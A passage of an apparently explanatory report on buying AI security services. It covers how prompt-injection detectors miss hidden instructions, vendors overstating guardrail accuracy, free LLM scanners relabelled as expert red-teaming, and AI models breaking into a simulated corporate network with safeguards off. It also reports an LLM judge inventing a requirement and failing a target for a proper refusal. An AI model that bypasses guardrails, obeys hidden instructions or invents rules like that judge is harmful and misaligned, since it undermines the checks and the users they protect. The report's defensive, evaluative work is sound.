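A filter can also fail against attackers who don't adapt, if their attacks differ from those its operator expected. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published prompt-injection detectors, one from Protect AI and two from Meta. For each detector, Biswas chose the threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate on one dataset, then used the same threshold on others. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. They did best on jailbreaks and worst on instructions that were hidden in documents and sounded harmless but changed what the model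 did.

False alarm rates also rose above 1%. Protect AI's detector, which had scored 91.6% on Lakera's benchmark, flagged 46% of a set of harmless prompts containing words that often appear in attacks.

On average, the detectors gave the attacks they missed less than about a 1% chance of being attacks, so sending borderline messages to a person for review is unlikely to catch them. All three detectors are small, and a larger one might do better. Biswas also tested a general model with 7 billion parameters as a detector. It made fewer mistakes overall, but it still missed 80.5% of the hidden instructions that sounded harmless, with equally high confidence.

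### "Marking your own homework"

In *The Guardrail Credibility Gap*, Mindgard says that sellers routinely claim accuracy of 95% to 98% and that buyers have no good way to check. The seller may supply the test prompts, which are often obvious ones, or point to public benchmarks it has known about for years. It may also invite the buyer to try some attacks, but a buyer who doesn't know how will ask the seller for advice. Mindgard calls this "marking your own homework" and compares it to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

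Mindgard recommends hiring independent specialists to test guardrails, a service it sells. Its evidence is thin. It says several customers found a large gap between a seller's claims and real performance, but gives no figures. It also says it has yet to see a guardrail it couldn't bypass. That is believable, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between products, because even a filter that fails once in 10,000 tries can be bypassed. The comparison with Volkswagen goes too far, because Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to behave differently during tests, and Mindgard offers no evidence that guardrail sellers do anything similar.

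Its main point holds up better because other people's data support it. Chen and colleagues' filter did far worse against an attacker who adapted, and Biswas's detectors did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. Wavestone's second test suggests the same about packaged prompts. When it attacked the AWS, Azure and Google filters with Promptfoo, each blocked 95% to 97% of the attacks. ML6 found that the same providers' filters caught 33% to 85% of attacks in Dutch. Language may explain part of the difference, but a test doesn't help anyone choose between products if they all get nearly full marks.

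If the furniture shop wants a retest it can trust, it can keep the original 1,000 prompts as a check that the guardrail works at all. It should add attacks the seller has never seen, and give a tester a fixed number of tries, say 50, to get an undeserved refund with the guardrail on, and the same number with it off. It should also run 1,000 real customer messages through the guardrail. If the guardrail flags 20, staff can read them in a few minutes and decide whether they would have wanted to turn those customers away.

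## AI-washing: ordinary scanners sold as AI security testing

AI-washing means overstating AI's role in a product or service. Gary Gensler used the term in December 2023, while chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to describe misstatements about AI, according to O'Melveny's *SEC Targets “AI Washing” in Charges Against Two Investment Advisers* (2024). Security companies now apply it to each other. XBOW's *10 Red Flags to Investigate When Evaluating AI Pentesting Vendors* (2026) warns buyers of "a fair amount of 'AI washing'" among sellers of AI penetration tests, which XBOW also sells.

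In security testing, the term covers at least three practices:

- running an ordinary web or network scan and calling it an assessment of an AI system
- running a free LLM scanner once and reporting the output under the seller's own brand
- running a conventional automated scan and selling it as a penetration test done by AI

The findings may be accurate in all three cases, but the seller misleads the client about what it tested, or about who or what did the testing.

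### An ordinary scan of an AI product

Suppose the furniture shop pays for an "AI security assessment". The report lists an outdated web server, a missing security setting and a login page that allows unlimited password guesses. The shop should fix all three, but a scanner would have found the same problems before the shop had an AI agent. The claim that somebody assessed the AI system is false, because nobody sent the agent an email with hidden instructions or checked whether it would show one customer another customer's letters.

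A reader can check for AI-washing by asking whether every finding could also occur in a product with no AI. If so, the assessment may have been an ordinary scan, but a thorough assessment can also produce only such findings. CodeWall's agent broke into McKinsey's AI platform with SQL injection, an attack that also works on software with no AI. An assessor who found that flaw and tried everything else without success would have had nothing more to report. The test also doesn't work on a report with no findings.

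The list of tests the assessors ran is a better guide than their findings to whether they tested the AI system. If they sent emails with hidden instructions, for example, they tested it, whatever they found. The seller of an ordinary scan could make its claim true by adding tests like these, or by calling the report a "website security scan". The buyer needs such a scan anyway, since many of the worst flaws in AI products are in the ordinary software around the model.

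Some scans are harder to classify. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners that check "skills", the add-ons people install to give the AI agent OpenClaw new abilities. One was VirusTotal, a general service for spotting malicious files. Another analysed the skill's code by fixed rules, and the third used a language model. Of the 61,990 skills that all three scanned, 24,148 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 446 by all three. The language model alone flagged 15,874, not necessarily correctly, and it caught only about 61% of the skills that should have been flagged according to the study's reference labels.

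If a seller ran only VirusTotal, an ordinary malware-scanning service, on the add-ons of the shop's agent, it could fairly say that it had checked them for known malware, but not that it had assessed their security. An add-on can do harm through a paragraph of plain English that contains no malicious code.

### How an LLM scanner works

An LLM scanner does test a language model, so its findings usually pass the test above. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, explain that they modelled their scanner on Nmap, a program that sends packets of data to a network and analyses the responses. garak does the same with prompts. Most LLM scanners follow roughly these steps:

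1. The tester connects the scanner to a target, which may be a bare model or a finished product such as the shop's chat page. Almost anything that takes text and returns text will do. garak can even test a dialogue system that contains no language model.
2. The scanner assembles its attacks. Some come from a stored list of prompts, and others come from a second language model that writes them during the test.
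3. It sends the prompts and records the replies. It may first alter a prompt, for example by paraphrasing it or putting it into code.
4. An evaluator, which is another name for a judge, decides whether each attack succeeded.
5. The scanner adds up the verdicts and produces a report.

garak mostly sends stored prompts and scores the replies with fixed rules. For one family of jailbreaks, it looks for phrases such as "Developer Mode" or "successfully jailbroken" in the reply. Its developers are frank about the drawbacks. They say that such rules detect only a single known problem, and that following a set plan can make an audit "brittle". For this reason, garak also includes a model that holds a conversation with the target and adapts its attacks to the replies.

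Microsoft's PyRIT relies more on language models. In its multi-turn attacks, one model talks to the target while another decides after each reply whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. With Promptfoo, the tester writes a configuration file naming the target and the tests to run, and the software can generate attacks and grade the replies. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) complain in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that all three tools leave the operator to write code, set parameters and interpret the output. They work for Dreadnode, which makes a rival tool, but the work they describe is also what a good consultant could add to a free scanner.

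A scanner's report can look more impressive than the work behind it. The scanner garak saves every prompt, reply and verdict, and produces a summary page where it can group the results under the OWASP top ten headings. A client who sees those headings might assume that an expert had considered each risk, when the software had only sorted its own results.

### A free scanner under a new name

Using garak in a paid assessment is legitimate. Its developers released it under an open-source licence and wanted non-experts to be able to use it. But a seller makes a false claim if it describes garak's output as the work of its "expert red team" or "proprietary attack engine". A client who believes this will probably also assume that someone chose the attacks for its product and checked the verdicts.

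In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, a Fujitsu team (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four free scanners: garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran the scanners against four language models, using about 5,000 prompts, then labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check how well the scanners judged whether attacks had succeeded. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, in one of garak's categories.

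The success rate also depended heavily on the scanner. These are the rates that the scanners reported for jailbreaks against two of the models:

| Scanner | Jailbreak prompts | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55% | 39% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 49% | 45% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9% | 7% |
| Giskard | 90 | 8% | 10% |

The scanners used different attacks and different evaluators, so the gaps don't show that any of them was wrong. But a seller could have chosen garak to alarm a client using GPT-4o, or Giskard to reassure them. If the report doesn't name the tool, the client can't tell that another one might have given a very different number.

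One fixed rule missed a successful attack because the reply lacked a colon. Evaluators that used language models were more reliable overall but made stranger mistakes. One added its own requirement that the target provide a way to report problems, then failed the target for only refusing to help hack a school's computers.

These results are from the second half of 2024, and developers have updated the tools since. But a newer study from Fujitsu, *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), found that garak's scoring was still a problem. The team ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models, and had both garak's default evaluators and a language model score the same replies. The two disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six. The team estimated that the choice of evaluator could move a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage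 points in either direction.

To find out which was right, they had GPT-5.2 independently score the replies in those 22 categories. garak's defaults agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies, and the language model agreed on 89%. In a category that tests whether the target goes along with false claims, garak's defaults agreed only 2% of the time. The defaults still did better than the language model in four categories.

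GPT-5.2 is an imperfect standard. Its verdicts matched those of one human, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 replies. The 72% figure also leaves out the three categories where the evaluators had mostly agreed, so it probably understates garak's accuracy across the whole scan.

A full scan cost about $15 in model use. Replacing the worst of the default evaluators with a language model raised the agreement from 72% to 82% for an extra 15 cents, and to nearly 89% for $1.66. A seller who runs garak once on its default settings and charges thousands of dollars for the report has therefore skipped an improvement that costs less than a cup of coffee. (The scan's price leaves out the labour of connecting garak to the client's product, which may be considerable.)

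A seller can make the claim true by naming the scanner, its version and its settings, and by saying what its own staff added, such as writing attacks about refunds and reading all the flagged replies. The shop can also look for the odd names of some garak categories, such as "Grandma" and "Goodside", which are unlikely to appear by coincidence in a report from a proprietary tool. If it suspects that it has bought a garak report, one of its programmers can run garak and compare the results.

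### A conventional scan sold as a penetration test by AI

"AI penetration test" can mean either that an AI system is being tested or that an AI system is doing the testing. A shop might order one to find out whether its refund agent is safe, and receive a test in which someone else's AI agent attacked its website. This could happen without the seller lying, and the shop still wouldn't know whether its refund agent is safe.

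Even when both sides mean a test by AI, the term covers very different products. XBOW says the term has no agreed meaning and can refer to anything from an "LLM wrapper around scanners" to agents that reason and combine several flaws into one attack. In a wrapper, conventional scanners find the flaws and a language model explains them. A seller of such a product who says that AI attacked the shop's website is making a false claim, because the AI only wrote about the results.

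A buyer can ask whether the list of findings would be the same with the language model switched off. If only the wording would change, AI didn't do the test. By this standard, the following products differ, though their makers describe all of them fairly openly:

- Madarson IT's *Kali AI v2* is an "autonomous penetration testing platform" that runs seven security tools, has Claude analyse the findings and produces a report.
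- pentest-ai has a language model coordinate a library of fixed tests, 60 of them for websites. Its documentation says that the model "doesn't replace the probes", so on an unfamiliar target it can catch only what the library covers.
- Intruder, a company that sells a vulnerability scanner, has added AI agents that investigate what the scanner finds.

Kali AI appears closest to a wrapper, though its model may do more than the sales page describes. Without its model, pentest-ai might run different tests or change their order, but it would have the same set to choose from. Intruder's agents might rule out false alarms or show that a minor finding is serious, which is part of a penetration tester's job. But an agent that investigates only what a scanner has flagged won't find a flaw the scanner missed.

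Madarson IT says that its reports are "white-label", which means that another company can put its own name on them. A consultancy could start a scan and send the resulting PDF to a client as its own penetration test. The client might then never see Madarson IT's description of the product, even if that description is accurate. There is no evidence that any customer of Madarson IT has done this.

The term "penetration test" was vague even before AI. Baloyi and colleagues, for example, use it for both vulnerability assessment, which lists possible weaknesses, and penetration testing proper. Compass IT Compliance's *The Penetration Testing Industry Has an Automation Problem* defines a real penetration test much more narrowly, as an attack by "a skilled professional", and says that using the name for automated tools "borders on misleading".

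Defining penetration testing as human work would rule out any AI, however good, and would protect consultancies more than their clients. The shop mostly cares whether the tester tried to exploit the flaws and changed its approach when something failed. A seller can prove this with a log of what the AI tried, what it learned and how it got in. XBOW similarly advises buyers to ask for an end-to-end demonstration and enough detail to reproduce each finding.

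XBOW also tells buyers to be wary if the AI seems "tacked on" to an older product. This advice is less useful, because an established scanner company can add a capable agent and a new company can build a wrapper. XBOW promotes its own product as one that "checks all the boxes".

### What AI attackers can do

Edgescan, a security company that favours combining automated tools with human experts, argues in *Why AI penetration testing is just expensive vulnerability scanning* that automation lacks an understanding of business logic, users' workflows and "attack methodology". This may describe many products on sale, but it is no longer true of AI in general.

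On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had not planted a way in, so the models had to find routes the designers hadn't intended.

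The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network has separate sections for office work, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the models began on an outside machine with no login details for the company's Windows systems. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research section's administrator without being told how. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

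No ordinary scanner works like this, so a seller whose product does could accurately call it an AI penetration test. But the conditions were easier than an attacker would face at many real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers, but nobody, human or AI, was responding to the intrusion. One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was switched off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip breaking into the outer ones.

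Some of these conditions matter less in a paid test than in a crime, because the client has given permission and may well ask its security staff not to interfere. The safeguards matter more, because they may block part of the work for a seller that rents the same model. AISI says its results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

The goal was also narrower than a client's, because an attacker needs only one way in and the shop wants to know about all of them. Zero Energy had no real users, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can find flaws in the business logic that Edgescan mentions. A model that can recover an administrator's password may still fail to detect that the shop's agent refunds the same lamp twice.

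A second outside evaluation found a similar jump in ability. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware, with tasks that include finding previously unknown flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

These results also make buyers' older complaints less informative. One participant in Gartner's August 2025 discussion *For those who have trialed an AI pentest solution* said that such tools scan widely and quickly but often miss problems that depend on context. That may still be true of a product that uses an old model or a fixed list of tests, so the shop should ask which model the seller uses and what the model is allowed to do.

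### How common the practice is

Nobody knows how often sellers relabel ordinary scans as AI security testing. Most of the evidence comes from companies that compete for the same work. XBOW wants buyers to distrust wrappers, Compass IT Compliance wants them to distrust automation, and Edgescan wants them to choose its mix of automation and human testing. XBOW names no offenders and gives no figures. Product pages are better evidence that scanners with a language model attached are on sale, but these sellers say what their products do, so they aren't AI-washing.

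The testimony is still plausible, because the deception would be cheap and hard to spot. A scan with garak costs about $15, and clients seldom publish the reports they receive. A researcher could collect a few dozen reports in confidence and compare them with the output of the common free scanners. That would catch reports copied from a scanner, but not reports in which the firm had reworded the results.

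### What regulators have punished

US regulators have acted against false claims about AI, but the best-known cases concern other industries. The SEC (2024) settled charges in March 2024 against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. O'Melveny calls these the first enforcement actions over AI-washing. Delphia had said it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would do well, but the SEC found that it didn't have the AI capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

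Later that year, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Evolv, whose scanners screen people for weapons at places such as schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its AI-powered system could find weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv sold physical security, but the case is closer to security testing because it concerned how well a product detects threats. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) describes the first charge as one of "false and unsubstantiated claims" about effectiveness. A company whose product does use AI can therefore still face FTC action if it lacks evidence that the AI works as advertised.

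The proposed order required Evolv to let certain schools cancel their contracts. According to DataGuidance, it also barred the company from misrepresenting its products' test results or use of AI. The order applies only to Evolv, but the FTC based it on a general ban on deceptive business practices. The SEC's cases relied on rules for investment advisers, which wouldn't apply to an ordinary security consultancy.

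A seller that says an AI attacked the shop's website, when a conventional scanner did all the work, would be in much the same position as Delphia. One that uses a real AI agent but can't support its claim to find 99% of flaws would be closer to Evolv. A consultancy that puts its logo on garak's output is harder to compare with either case, because a real scanner did test the model. Anyone bringing a complaint would have to show that the consultancy misled the shop about something that mattered to its decision to buy, such as whether an expert had checked the results.

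## Assessment quality: why buyers struggle to see it and how they test for it

A seller can charge thousands of dollars for a $15 scan only if its clients can't tell the scan from expert work. The quality of an assessment depends on the share of serious flaws within its scope that the assessors find, and on how accurately they describe them. Assessors can't report that share, because nobody knows how many serious flaws there are in total.

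### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard economic account of markets in which buyers can't judge quality, using second-hand cars as the example. Owners know whether their cars are good or bad ("lemons"), but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale is then worse, so buyers offer less and more owners decide not to sell.

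Akerlof showed that this can destroy a market completely. Suppose cars are worth between 0 and 2 units to their owners, evenly spread, and 50% more to buyers. Every car ought to change hands, but at a price p, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth p/2 to its owner and ¾p to a buyer, who won't pay p for it. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold.

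*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) uses the same argument to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones, even where sellers compete. The argument applies in much the same way to AI assessments. Suppose a thorough assessment costs the seller $20,000 and is worth $30,000 to the client, while a quick scan costs almost nothing and is worth $2,000. If clients think that half of all sellers are thorough, they will pay at most $16,000. Thorough sellers lose money at that price, so they leave or start selling scans. They can stay in business only if clients believe that at least 64% of sellers are thorough.

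The argument has three premises:

1. Sellers know how good their assessments are, but buyers can't tell before they pay.
2. Buyers seldom find out afterwards.
3. Buyers can compare prices but not quality, so they choose on price.

### Do the premises hold?

Buyers seem to have trouble judging quality in advance. In *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, Bos (2025) says that clients receive wildly different quotes for the "same" penetration test, and that some firms run a few automated scans and fill in a template. CodeAnt AI says most companies choose penetration testers as they would any software supplier, by reading websites, calling references and negotiating the price, and that this works poorly. Both sources are sellers with a commercial interest in having buyers scrutinize their competitors.

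*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes a small experiment that provides better evidence. It used a login page built with two serious flaws that automated tools would miss. In one, a misspelled line in the server's reply contained a cookie that gave administrator access to anyone who set it by hand. In the other, the page sent back a scrambled database query that contained the password. The experimenter hired seven freelancers from an online marketplace, all with overwhelmingly positive reviews, for $20 to $400 each.

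Five of the seven testers found neither flaw, and none found both. The $400 tester found the cookie flaw. A $40 tester got past the login with the password but misdiagnosed the cause. Two others reported breaking into the server, but they had logged into a decoy set up to watch them. One ran a malicious script that the experimenter had left as a trap.

The testers were the cheapest on the market, and one of the flaws resembled a puzzle more than code a real programmer would write. Even so, earlier clients had given good reviews to testers who mostly ran automated tools, which suggests that those clients never discovered what the testers had missed.

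A car owner learns about the car by driving it, but a company learns almost nothing about its assessor if nobody attacks its AI agent. Even a successful attack is weak evidence that the assessor did poor work. In Anderson's example of a product with a million bugs, a defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds 100,000 of them, while an attacker who tests for 1,000 hours finds one. There is still a 90% chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug.

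The claim that sellers know their own quality is more doubtful. In a reply to Anderson, Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers are as ill-informed as buyers, which makes security a market for "silver bullets" instead of lemons. The post cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, regardless of how many incidents it had suffered. The survey is evidence that buyers are ill-informed, but not that sellers are. Still, a start-up that runs garak on its default settings may believe that it has tested a client's agent well. It could then answer every question truthfully and still mislead the client, so the client needs some way to measure the work.

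Buyers don't choose on price alone. Anderson says managers often buy products they know to be poor from well-known suppliers, because nobody gets fired for it. Expensive tests also still sell. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* reports that conventional tests typically cost from $1,000 to more than $100,000. Some of that range reflects the size of the job, but some clients evidently pay more in the hope of getting better work.

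Akerlof lists several institutions that help buyers in such markets. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, but no assessor can sensibly guarantee that an AI agent is secure. A brand name gives the seller a reason to do good work, because disappointed customers can go elsewhere, but they will only do so if they notice that the work was poor. Licences and certificates may help more. Among the seven freelancers, the two who found a flaw both claimed to hold the OSCP, a certificate with a practical hacking exam. Three of the five who found nothing claimed some training or certification as a "Certified Ethical Hacker". Seven people are too few to rank the two certificates, and neither certificate was designed to test whether someone can attack an AI agent.

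### Buyers who want a certificate

Like many SOC 2 clients, some buyers mainly want a clean report to show somebody else, so they don't mind that an assessment's quality is hard to see. Anderson described how the same motive affected an older scheme, the Common Criteria, an international successor to the US government's "Orange Book". The government evaluated products it intended to use under the Orange Book, but under the Common Criteria the product's vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Anderson says this led vendors to shop around for whoever would give their products "the easiest ride", by asking fewer questions, charging less or finishing sooner.

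The threat of losing its licence was supposed to keep an evaluator honest. In the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson had worked on, the scheme had never proved satisfactory. Disputed cases are the most likely to have gone badly, so they don't show how the scheme performed in general.

The lemons argument needs adjusting when a buyer wants a certificate, because that buyer may recognise a weak assessment and prefer it. Giving that buyer better information won't help, but having someone else choose the assessor might. For example, if a hotel chain wants proof that the furniture shop's agent is safe before ordering through it, the chain could choose the assessor itself, even if the shop pays.

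### How much conventional tests differ

Research on ordinary software suggests that results depend heavily on who does the testing and how. *The Use of Application Scanners in Software Product Quality Assessment* (2016) compared three web scanners, which reported zero, three and eight vulnerabilities, though nobody checked whether the 11 were real.

People's results vary too. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021) describes an exercise in which student teams tested software independently, exploring it freely, and recorded more than 450 vulnerabilities. Many were duplicates and some were mistaken, which left 191 distinct vulnerabilities. The median rate was about 2.5 an hour. At that rate, finding all 191 would take more than 75 hours, even if they never got harder to find, so a one-week test would probably miss many of them.

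The number of findings is a poor measure of quality because it depends on the technique. *An empirical case study comparing vulnerability detection techniques on a Java application* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared four techniques on a medical records system, and automated analysis of the source code produced the most findings. More findings do not necessarily make an assessment more useful. A furniture shop that receives a list of 200 minor coding faults is not necessarily better off than one that receives a report of a single working refund attack.

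These studies involved scanners, students and ordinary software. They make large differences between AI assessors likely, but they don't show how large.

### OWASP's criteria for buyers

On 4 February 2026, OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* to try to make assessment quality easier to see. It covers both consultancies and automated tools. According to Help Net Security, it is for people who have to decide under pressure, such as security chiefs and purchasing departments.

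The guide divides AI products into simple and advanced systems, and expects different skills from an assessor for each.

| | Simple systems | Advanced systems |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Customer chatbots, staff assistants, document search | Agents that use tools, groups of agents that share work |
| Attacks an assessor should be able to carry out | Long manipulative conversations, false personas, tampering with what the search retrieves | Misusing tools, planting instructions in memory, spreading bad instructions between agents |
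| Suggested metrics | Jailbreak success, guardrail bypasses, invented answers, severity of leaks | Unsafe tool calls, tool misfires, contamination between agents |

The furniture shop's agent looks like a chatbot to customers, but it can pay refunds, so it belongs in the advanced column. One attack in that category is getting an agent with an ordinary user's permissions to call an administrator's tools. For advanced systems, the guide also treats "stateful" testing as a minimum, in which the assessor checks whether something the agent reads in one session can change what it does in a later one.

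The guide lists good and bad signs for a quick first screening. Good signs include reproducible attacks that span several messages, custom tests that lead to new findings, human review of severe findings, and reports that explain what a technical failure would mean for the business. Bad signs include stock jailbreak collections passed off as original work and vague promises of "one-click" testing or complete coverage.

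Most of the suggested metrics are rates and have the same weaknesses as an attack success rate. Some also need a definition. If a seller reports a 12% "contamination rate", for example, the buyer should ask what one agent had to do to another for it to count as contamination.

The guide's advice about data matters even to a small buyer. Transcripts from a test of the shop's agent may include customers' names, addresses and complaints. OWASP expects the seller to explain how long it keeps such data, who can see it, how it separates one client's data from another's, and whether it sends any to outside model providers. An assessor that uses another company's model to judge replies may send every reply to that company, which is easy to overlook. For sensitive systems, the guide recommends considering tools that the client can run on its own machines. It also calls for a safe copy of the product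 for destructive tests, so that the assessors don't issue real refunds.

OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists a later publication, the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which describes an eight-phase method for testers. A buyer could ask an assessor which of these phases its quote covers.

### Who wrote and paid for the guide

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, which relies on volunteers, developed the criteria. The guide's web page lists no individual authors, but sellers' employees, including Modalavalasa of the start-up Straiker, contribute to the project's work.

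Sellers also help fund the project. OWASP charges sponsors $7,500 to $35,000 a year, depending on their size and the level of sponsorship. In return, according to OWASP's *Become A Sponsor*, they get benefits such as having their logo in each publication. OWASP says sponsorship doesn't affect the project's governance. OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* lists HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks and Snyk, all of which sell security products. Straiker's entry includes a claim of "99% detection accuracy" but doesn't name the test. In March, OWASP (2026) announced eight new sponsors, including NeuralTrust and Fujitsu, and noted that larger companies had bought five former sponsors, including Lakera.

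None of this shows that sponsors influenced the guide, and its advice to distrust opaque scores and claims of complete coverage would hurt some of them. Any bias is more likely to be in the features the guide treats as normal, such as detailed logs and tests that run with every software update. Automated platforms can easily provide these, while a two-person consultancy may struggle to do so even if its testers are excellent.

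A listing on OWASP's map of red-teaming suppliers also doesn't mean that OWASP approves of the seller. Sellers submitted their own entries through OWASP's online form, and OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* says the directory is not "an endorsement".

### What a checklist can verify

Sellers soon began to describe how well they met the criteria. usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0”* (2026) says the guide confirms much of what the firm has long done. It also criticizes the guide for dividing systems too broadly into simple and advanced, giving automated tools too much prominence, and neglecting the websites, apps and servers around the AI.

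The criticism of the two categories is fair, since even a basic chatbot may be connected to internal systems. But usd sells human-led penetration tests of whole systems, so it stands to benefit from all three criticisms. OWASP covers conventional security testing in separate guidance, though a buyer who reads only the vendor guide may not know that.

Other sellers were less critical. Airia's *Prevent AI Agent Failures Before They Impact Your Business* (2026) says the company "delivers the outcomes OWASP's framework demands" and supports this with stories about unnamed clients. Noma Security published its own account of the criteria in March. NHI Mgmt Group then published a summary of it labelled "independent analysis", although the summary draws on Noma's announcement.

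Sellers have also written checklists, which tend to put the seller's strengths first. XBOW's *How to Run an AI Application Pentesting Vendor RFP* begins its list of the strongest criteria with autonomous capability, which XBOW sells. Protectt.ai's *How to Choose the Right AI Red Teaming Vendor in 2026* gives 15 criteria and then recommends Protectt.ai as offering "over 10,000 tailored adversarial tactics" and few false positives, without giving a false-positive rate.

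Some of their questions are still useful. In its May 2026 list of red flags, XBOW tells buyers to question promises of zero false positives and to ask whether they can try the product on their own systems or only in the seller's demonstration. Xint suggests asking for the false-positive rate on real code instead of benchmarks. Both lists are about AI that performs penetration tests, so buyers who want an AI product tested would have to adapt them.

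A checklist can settle questions that a document or a setting can answer. The shop can read a seller's data retention policy, check whether its logs record tool calls, and find out whether it offers retests. A checklist is much less useful for judging skill. If the shop asks "Do you test agents over several messages?", every seller will say yes, and that will be true even of a seller that only sends three stock messages. The shop also can't use a checklist to find out how hard a seller's testers will work on its agent next month.

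A question separates good sellers from bad ones only if the bad ones find it harder to answer. "How would you get our agent to refund a lamp that arrived intact?" is better than any yes-or-no question, because a seller who only runs packaged prompts will have little to say. The shop can also drop sellers who can't explain their method at all, which takes an hour and may remove the worst of them.

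### Evidence from the seller's work

A sample report costs nothing and shows how the seller thinks. XBOW advises asking for one written for a real customer. The buyer should look for findings that could only have come from that customer's product, attacks with a stated consequence, and a list of what the assessors didn't test. However, the seller will send its best report, with the details blacked out.

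Raw transcripts of the shop's own test are better evidence, because the seller can't choose a flattering client. They show whether the tester changed approach after a refusal. If the agent requires a photograph of the broken lamp, a good tester might send a picture of someone else's lamp, while a scanner would go on to the next prompt. The shop can also compare the time stamps with the bill. If the seller billed for 40 hours but sent all 1,000 prompts in 50 minutes one night, the shop should ask how it spent the rest of the time. The contract should require the seller to provide the transcripts, since it may be reluctant to hand them over later.

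The individual tester may matter more than the firm's reputation. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (Happe and Cito, 2023) describes a chronic shortage of penetration testers. A seller with more contracts than experts may be tempted to send whoever is free. A buyer can ask for the testers' names and an hour's conversation with them. The buyer can also have the names and the number of days written into the contract, which prevents the seller from winning the job with a famous researcher and then giving it to a trainee.

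In a paid trial, several sellers each get a day or two to test the same product before the client awards the main contract. Payment makes serious work more likely, and the client can compare the results directly. A trial works best on a system the client knows well. Milliman, for example, had built the agent that DeepKeep attacked, so it was in a good position to judge whether the findings made sense. But because sellers know they are competing, they may send people who won't work on the main contract.

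Retests check whether the findings are accurate. Before changing anything, the shop's programmers should repeat each attack from the report. If the attack works at first but stops working after they fix the cause that the assessors identified, the diagnosis was probably right. A retest would have shown that the $40 freelancer reported the wrong cause. It would not reveal flaws that the assessors missed.

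### Planted flaws

The shop can plant flaws to estimate how much its assessors miss. Its programmers add several to a test copy of the agent, don't tell the assessors what they are, and count how many appear in the report. If the assessors find seven out of ten, their detection rate for these flaws is 70%.

The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of about 35% to 93% for seven out of ten, so planted flaws are a poor way to rank decent sellers. If two firms each had a 55% chance of finding each of ten flaws, one would still beat the other by three or more about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of telling a 70% firm from a 40% firm, the shop would need to test each firm on about 40 planted flaws.

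They are much better at exposing a seller who hardly tests at all. The shop might plant only five flaws, each of a different kind:

- The agent obeys hidden text in emails.
- The document search returns another customer's letters.
- The tool server pays the same refund twice.
- The system prompt contains a working password for a test database.
- The staff login page allows unlimited guesses.

An ordinary web scanner might find the login flaw, and a jailbreak scanner might get the password. An assessor with a 70% chance of finding each flaw would miss all five only about once in 400 tests. If the assessors find none, the shop should first check that all five flaws worked and were within the agreed scope. If so, it can be fairly sure something went wrong.

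The same method gives a rough estimate of how many real flaws remain. Suppose the assessors find seven of ten planted flaws and also report 14 real ones. If the real flaws were as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 14 / 0.7 = 20 in total, so about six remain. With the interval above, the total could be from 15 to 40. The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted flaws are. Programmers tend to plant mistakes they understand, so the test may miss the kinds they never thought of, which are often the ones that hurt them later.

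The shop could hold back a fifth of the fee until the assessors have found at least three of the five planted flaws, as a substitute for the guarantee Akerlof describes. A firm with a 70% chance of finding each flaw would be paid in full 84% of the time, and one with a 20% chance only 6% of the time. Some good firms would refuse these terms, and others might spend the week hunting for planted flaws instead of real ones. The shop may do better to keep the whole fee fixed and use the result to decide whether to hire the firm again.

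### Two independent teams

A buyer with more money can hire two teams to test the same product separately and compare their reports. Suppose one finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with six in common. Together they have found 16. The first team found six of the second team's 10 flaws, so it seems to find about 60% of what is there. If its 12 flaws are 60% of the total, there are about 20 flaws, and four remain unfound. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way:

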